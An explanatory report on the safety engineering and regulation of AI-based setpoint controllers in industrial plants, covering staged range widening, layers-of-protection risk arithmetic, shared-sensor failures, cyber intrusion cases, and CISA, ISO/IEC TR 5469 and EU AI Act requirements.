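Suppose engineers measure a plant's energy use at the old setpoint and at $b$ above and below it, each with a standard error of 1% of normal energy use. They fit a quadratic curve to predict the saving from moving the setpoint by 5 °C. If $b$ is 1 °C, the standard error of that prediction is about 31 percentage points, too large for the prediction to be useful. If $b$ is 2.5 °C, it is about 5 points. The narrower test would need about 36 times as many measurements to match the precision of the wider one, and the curve might still change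 shape outside the tested range.

Constraints are a more serious problem than energy use, because a wrong prediction there could damage equipment. One cautious method assumes a worst-case slope. Suppose a compressor's outlet temperature has reached 140 °C at the edge of the permitted range, its limit is 150 °C, and engineers are confident that it rises by no more than 5 °C per unit of the pressure setpoint. They can widen the range by $10/5 = 2$ units. If the true slope is 3 °C, the temperature at the new edge is 146 °C, and the next stage can add 0.8 units. The stages shrink as the temperature approaches its limit:

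| Stage | Range added | Temperature at the new edge | Share of the possible widening so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 units | 146.0 °C | 60% |
| 2 | 0.8 units | 148.4 °C | 84% |
| 3 | 0.32 units | 149.4 °C | 94% |

If the true slope were only 1 °C, three stages would reach 49% of the possible widening. The process is slow if the assumed slope is too pessimistic and unsafe if it is optimistic. The example also leaves out disturbances and measurement noise, which would require a margin.

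Researchers have automated this kind of expansion. In *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023), a statistical model gives an upper bound for each constrained quantity at every possible controller setting. A setting counts as safe if all its bounds are below the limit. The algorithm then looks for "expanders", which are safe settings where a good measurement might prove that another setting is safe too. Sometimes no expanders exist and the original search has no solution, so the paper uses a relaxed version of the search.

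Exploration can stall for a similar reason when the safety requirement is strict. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) reports that regions close to the safety threshold are bottlenecks that slow exploration and may stop it before the program has found everything that is safe. *GoSafe* (2021), a method for robots, notes that fully expanding the safe region takes many experiments, and suggests stopping when the region is big enough. Where the plant has several separate safe regions, it helps to use them. In the simulations of *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (2017), the program learned more per sample when it drew actions from up to 14 safe regions than when it drew from one.

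Some methods find the boundary by crossing it. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) describes a simulated agent that learned to stay safe from nearly every state where safety was possible. Learning took 196 samples over 20 episodes. During those episodes the agent entered the failure region four times, which would be acceptable in a simulator but not with a real compressor.

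Each stage also has to last long enough to include difficult conditions. Thirty days without a breach show, with 95% confidence, only that breaches occur on at most about 10% of days with similar weather and load. A range that operators approve after a mild spring is largely untested for August. Operators could use a state-dependent limit and widen it only for conditions the plant has already met, but the range would then stay narrow in hot weather until the plant has run through some.

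The early stages of widening the range usually bring in the most money. With a quadratic cost, widening the range from zero to half the distance to the optimum captures 75% of the gain, so operators can stop early and give up little of the gain. With a linear cost and an optimum at a constraint, the last degree is worth as much as the first, so the incentive to keep widening stays the same up to the constraint.

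## What risk remains when every safeguard works as designed?

A learned controller that saves money by running a plant closer to its operating constraints also brings it closer to the point where a trip system shuts it down. The trip system may then have to act more often, even if every setpoint stays within its range and every model check works correctly. Trip systems occasionally fail, so relying on them more often means more accidents in the long run.

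### From more trips to more accidents

Engineers call each occasion on which a protection layer has to act a demand. To estimate how often demands end in an accident, they use layers of protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies the frequency of demands by the probability that each layer fails:

$$f = D \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots$$

Here $D$ is the number of demands a year, each $p$ is the probability that one layer fails when needed, and $f$ is the number of hazardous events a year. Suppose a plant's only layer is a trip system that faces 0.1 demands a year and fails once in 100 demands. The plant then has $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$ hazardous events a year, or one in 1,000 years. If operating closer to the limits raises demands to 0.3 a year, hazardous events rise to 0.003 a year, or one in about 330 years, even with the trip system unchanged.

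Getting back to 0.001 would require the trip to fail only once in 300 demands. Engineers could achieve this by testing the trip more often. If hidden faults develop at a rate of $\lambda$ a year and engineers test it every $T$ years, its average probability of failure is about $\lambda T/2$. With $\lambda$ at 0.02, a yearly test gives the original 0.01, and a test every four months gives 0.0033. This assumes that each test finds every fault and leaves the trip in working order.

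A small change of setpoint can be enough to triple the demands. If a temperature varies smoothly around its average with a normal distribution, the number of times a year it rises past a trip point $m$ degrees above that average is

$$D = \nu\, e^{-m^2/(2\sigma^2)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\nu$ is the number of times a year the temperature rises through its average. With $\sigma$ at 1 °C and one such rise an hour, a trip point 4.77 °C above the average gives 0.1 demands a year. Moving the average just 0.24 °C closer gives 0.3.

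Real temperatures seldom follow a normal distribution that far from the average, and many demands come from failed pumps or stuck valves, so the true increase could be much smaller. If better loops halve $\sigma$, the average can move 2.4 °C closer to the trip point without adding any demands. An operator can check by counting near-trips before and after the learned controller starts, since trips themselves will be too rare to count at these frequencies.

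A trip usually protects against several causes at once, which makes it easy to underestimate the effect of a learned controller. Suppose the controller's own faults place 0.02 demands a year on the trip. Alone, they add only 0.0002 hazardous events a year. But operating closer to the trip limit also leaves less time to correct every other fault, so the existing causes might now produce 0.28 demands a year instead of 0.1. Chambers, in a paper for the Hazards 30 conference, compares analysing a single initiating event with analysing several together. The combined analysis is safer for a learned controller, because most of the extra risk in this example comes from faults other than the controller's own.

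The input numbers are often weak. After the 2005 fuel-depot explosion at Buncefield, England, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) compared several companies' LOPA studies of overfilled tanks in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *The "original" LOPA*, HSE questioned how representative the data behind the event frequencies and failure probabilities were. Those studies covered ordinary tanks and gauges, which have a far longer record than learned controllers.

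### How much credit can the safeguards claim?

IEC 61511, the international standard for trip systems in the process industries, requires engineers to keep the trip system separate and independent enough that the basic process control system, which runs the plant's ordinary loops, can't compromise its reliability. The exception is when they qualify the control system to the same standard. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* quotes this rule as good practice for British sites.

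Engineers may count the control system as a protection layer for at most a tenfold reduction in risk. To claim more, they have to design and manage it to IEC 61511. If the control system caused the problem, they may count at most one control-system layer, which has to be separate from the part that failed. The Petro Solutions' *Guidelines for Counting Multiple Functions in One BPCS as IPLs* explains that layer of protection analysis (LOPA) relies on each layer being independent of the initiating event and of the other layers.

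These rules greatly reduce the credit that a learned controller's safeguards can earn. Suppose the controller requests a dangerous setpoint once every two years. An optimistic analyst might give the range limit, the model check and reversion a factor of ten each:

| What the analyst counts | Demands on the trip per year | Hazardous events per year |
|---|---|---|
| Three safeguards, a factor of ten each | 0.0005 | 0.000005 |
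| One separate control-system layer | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| No layer, because all three run in the part that failed | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The three safeguards may well stop more bad setpoints than assumed in the lower rows. The standard limits the risk reduction credited to them because one software fault or one wrong reading could disable all three.

It also limits how reliable anyone may assume the control system to be. Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* describes a floor of $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures an hour, or about one every 11 years. An engineer who wants to assume a lower rate has to treat the controller as safety equipment. Demonstrating even the permitted rate with 95% confidence would take about 34 years of operation without a dangerous failure. Retraining a controller every day, as the BCOOLER team did, arguably restarts that period each time.

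### One sensor behind several safeguards

At Buncefield, a tank's gauge stuck while petrol was still flowing in. The control room's display showed a steady level, and the alarms that relied on the gauge stayed silent, as they should have at that reading. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it didn't work. The tank overflowed, and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people.

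The switch had stopped working after a test because the people who installed and used it didn't understand the padlock that held its test lever in place. According to a chart of the accident's causes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the company responsible for installation and maintenance didn't realise that the design was unsuitable as an independent safeguard. A British draft standard, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Safety Integrity for Overfill Prevention Systems for Bulk Fuel Storage Tanks*, calls for automatic overfill protection that is physically and electrically separate from the tank's gauging system.

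A learned controller, its model check and its reversion trigger often share sensors in the same way. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in ten demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100. If a fifth of each one's failures come from a sensor that they share, the probability that both fail is

$$0.2 \times 0.1 + (0.8 \times 0.1)^2 = 0.0264,$$

or about once in 38 demands. A third safeguard that reads the same sensor would remove only part of the second term. A second sensor would help more, provided that it works differently or sits in a different place, so that dirt or a bad calibration is less likely to affect both.

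### Damage within the permitted range

Frequent small moves wear equipment out. Suppose a steam valve heats the tank in the earlier examples, with the same gain of 10 percentage points per degree. If a learned controller alternately raises and lowers the setpoint by 1 °C every ten minutes, the valve jumps 10 points 144 times a day, or more than 14 full strokes in total. A step limit of 1 °C permits all of these moves. Similarly, a two-hour minimum on/off time allows a chiller six starts a day, or 2,190 a year, where the incumbent controller might have started it 365 times.

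The Darmstadt controller similarly switched its storage tank constantly, though the three-day trial was too short to show any wear. Designers can penalize each move in the reward, but then they have to estimate what a valve stroke or a chiller start costs. Comparing the monthly count of strokes and starts with the incumbent controller's requires no such estimate.

Some harms don't appear in the measurements. A building's hot-water store might have a permitted range of 50–65 °C. A controller rewarded for saving energy will tend to choose 50 °C, which cuts heat loss to a 20 °C room by a quarter compared with 60 °C. British practice is to store hot water at 60 °C or more, because *Legionella* bacteria, which can cause a fatal pneumonia, multiply between about 20 and 45 °C. Water that leaves the store at 50 °C can cool into that range in long pipes. The temperature sensor in the store would still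 read 50 °C, within the permitted range, and a laboratory test might reveal the bacteria weeks later.

In this case an engineer who knows about the hazard can raise the lower limit to 60 °C. An effect that nobody has thought of is harder to protect against, since the incumbent may have prevented it without anyone knowing why its setpoint was so high. The published results from Darmstadt, Meta and the Chinese data centre concern energy, cost and temperature, so they provide little evidence about such effects. The simulated gas platform is a partial parallel, because the agent couldn't read one of the temperatures that went outside their limits.

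Plants also change after engineers have approved the limits. In the earlier example of widening a compressor's pressure range in stages, the outlet temperature at the edge of the final range was 149.4 °C, against a limit of 150 °C. If dirt in a cooler later adds 3 °C, the outlet reaches 152.4 °C at a setpoint that engineers had shown to be safe. Dirt builds up gradually enough for a scheduled check to catch the problem, but a sudden change, like the fall in plasma current during the EXL-50U experiment, leaves no time for a check.

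*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (Institution of Engineering and Technology, 2024) warns that AI makes a system more complex, which can harm its integrity when engineers modify it in service. It recommends controlling changes to the data, algorithm, third-party software and hardware. For a learned setpoint controller, engineers should also control changes to the tuning of the PID loops.

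### An intruder with the learned controller's authority

A learned controller needs a way to write setpoints, often over a network from a server outside the plant. An intruder who takes over that connection can do anything the controller is allowed to do. Range and rate limits still apply if the plant's own equipment enforces them, but engineers usually choose those limits to guard against accidental errors. An intruder could time permitted setpoint changes to cause the largest overshoot, which a trained policy would do only by accident.

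In February 2021 the sheriff of Pinellas County, Florida, announced that someone had gained remote access to the water treatment plant in Oldsmar and raised the setpoint for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator noticed and changed it back. A former city manager said in 2023 that an employee had probably made the change by mistake. A range limit in the dosing controller would have blocked the change whether it was deliberate or a mistake, but it wouldn't have stopped an increase within the range.

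An intruder may be able to manipulate a learned controller by falsifying its inputs, without writing a setpoint. The Stuxnet malware, which security researchers discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant and replayed earlier, normal readings to hide the change. A learned controller that received such readings would choose setpoints for conditions that no longer held, and a model check based on the same readings would approve them. An intruder could also falsify weather forecasts or electricity prices, which come from outside the plant. A false price close to zero could lead a controller to choose the setpoint that uses the most energy within its allowed range.

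Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) can't give a meaningful figure for the risk of deliberate attack. It multiplies the layers' probabilities of failure on the assumption that they fail independently, but an intruder can attack several layers. In 2017, malware known as Triton targeted the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which should act when everything else has failed. Kenexis notes that IEC 61511 now also requires a security risk assessment.

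### The joint government guidance

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025), a notice to water utilities, adds that attackers increasingly target these systems.

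The guidance is voluntary. Its four principles cover understanding AI, deciding whether the plant needs it, governing and testing it, and building in oversight and fallbacks. Among other things, CISA and its partners advise operators to:

- check first whether an established technology would do the job
- test AI away from the working plant before connecting it
- keep a way back to conventional automation or manual control, with set thresholds for using it
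- log AI decisions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines
- limit active control by AI without a human in the loop

The last recommendation suits a learned setpoint controller badly, because a person can't properly review hundreds of decisions a day. But the guidance also suggests that AI that directly influences control could use safety thresholds, other sensors or changes of state to bring a person in, which is closer to what a working installation could do. The agencies are firmer about language models, writing that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

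CISA and its partners also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no standing access to the plant. Their example is a program that predicts maintenance needs and can only read data. A cloud program that writes setpoints can't work entirely that way, because the setpoints have to reach the plant. The plant can still limit what comes in, for instance by having a local computer fetch a short list of numbers, discard everything else and apply its own range and rate limits. Running the learned controller on site removes the internet link, but not the risk from an intruder who is already inside the plant's network.

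### Functional-safety documents for AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is an international technical report on AI and functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report offers guidance, not requirements, and notes that some established safety standards forbid AI.

The report sorts AI by how close it is to a safety function. At level A, the AI works inside the safety system, and at level B it helps to develop one. At level C, it isn't part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly, for example by changing how often a safety system has to act. At level D, good separation keeps it from having any effect on a safety function. A learned controller that runs a plant closer to its trip point fits level C. An operator who wants to claim level D would have to show that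 the controller hasn't changed how often the safety system has to act.

The difference matters because at level D existing safety methods are enough and the AI may keep learning in operation. At level C, the classification table allows training only during development, which would rule out BCOOLER's daily retraining. According to the report, deep-learning models are also likely to fall into one of its two harder technology classes. At level C, one of these classes needs extra verification methods, and no adequate methods were known for the other in 2024.

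TR 5469 suggests supervising the AI with a conventional backup that takes over when a monitor detects a problem, a supervisory function that keeps the AI's outputs within safe limits, or several AI models that vote. It warns that a simple limit can be so tight that the AI merely imitates the limiter and no longer provides a benefit, much as when operators clamp an optimiser. Output limits are also usually not enough for a plant that responds slowly, where safety depends on the plant's state. The report recommends a calculated safe region for such plants, as in the Simplex architecture.

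*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies the scheme to ships refuelling with hydrogen. An AI forecasts how a leak will spread so operators can act early, while a separate conventional system shuts off the flow when the gas reaches a flammable concentration. The paper classes the AI as level D. The forecast and the shutdown use the same sensor readings, so a sensor that reads too low could delay both. The AI can't disable the shutdown, which is the concern of level D, but it adds little protection against a faulty sensor of this kind.

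A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will turn much of this into requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from Germany's standards body, Part 1 will also cover conventional safety functions that keep systems that use AI safe, the kind of protection most learned setpoint controllers would need. The comment period for a draft of Part 3, which gives examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development.

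### When does the EU's AI Act apply?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties for ordinary commercial uses on "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. That list does not cover a controller for an office building's chillers, but it could cover one that chooses temperatures for a town's heating network, though only if the controller counts as a safety component.

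The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers health, safety or property. For critical infrastructure, its preamble describes safety components more narrowly, as those that directly protect people or the infrastructure itself but aren't necessary for the system to function. Examples include equipment that monitors water pressure or controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. A setpoint controller that only saves energy, with an independent trip below it, doesn't resemble those examples. A controller whose failure could burst a water main, with nothing else to prevent it, has a much weaker case for exemption. The operator's analysis of what happens when the controller fails is therefore useful as legal evidence as well as an engineering estimate.

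For a high-risk system, the provider has to design the controller so that people can not only stop it but also understand its limits, guard against automation bias and override its output. The organisation that uses it has to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It also has to monitor the controller's operation and keep its logs for at least six months.

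These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for critical infrastructure. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).
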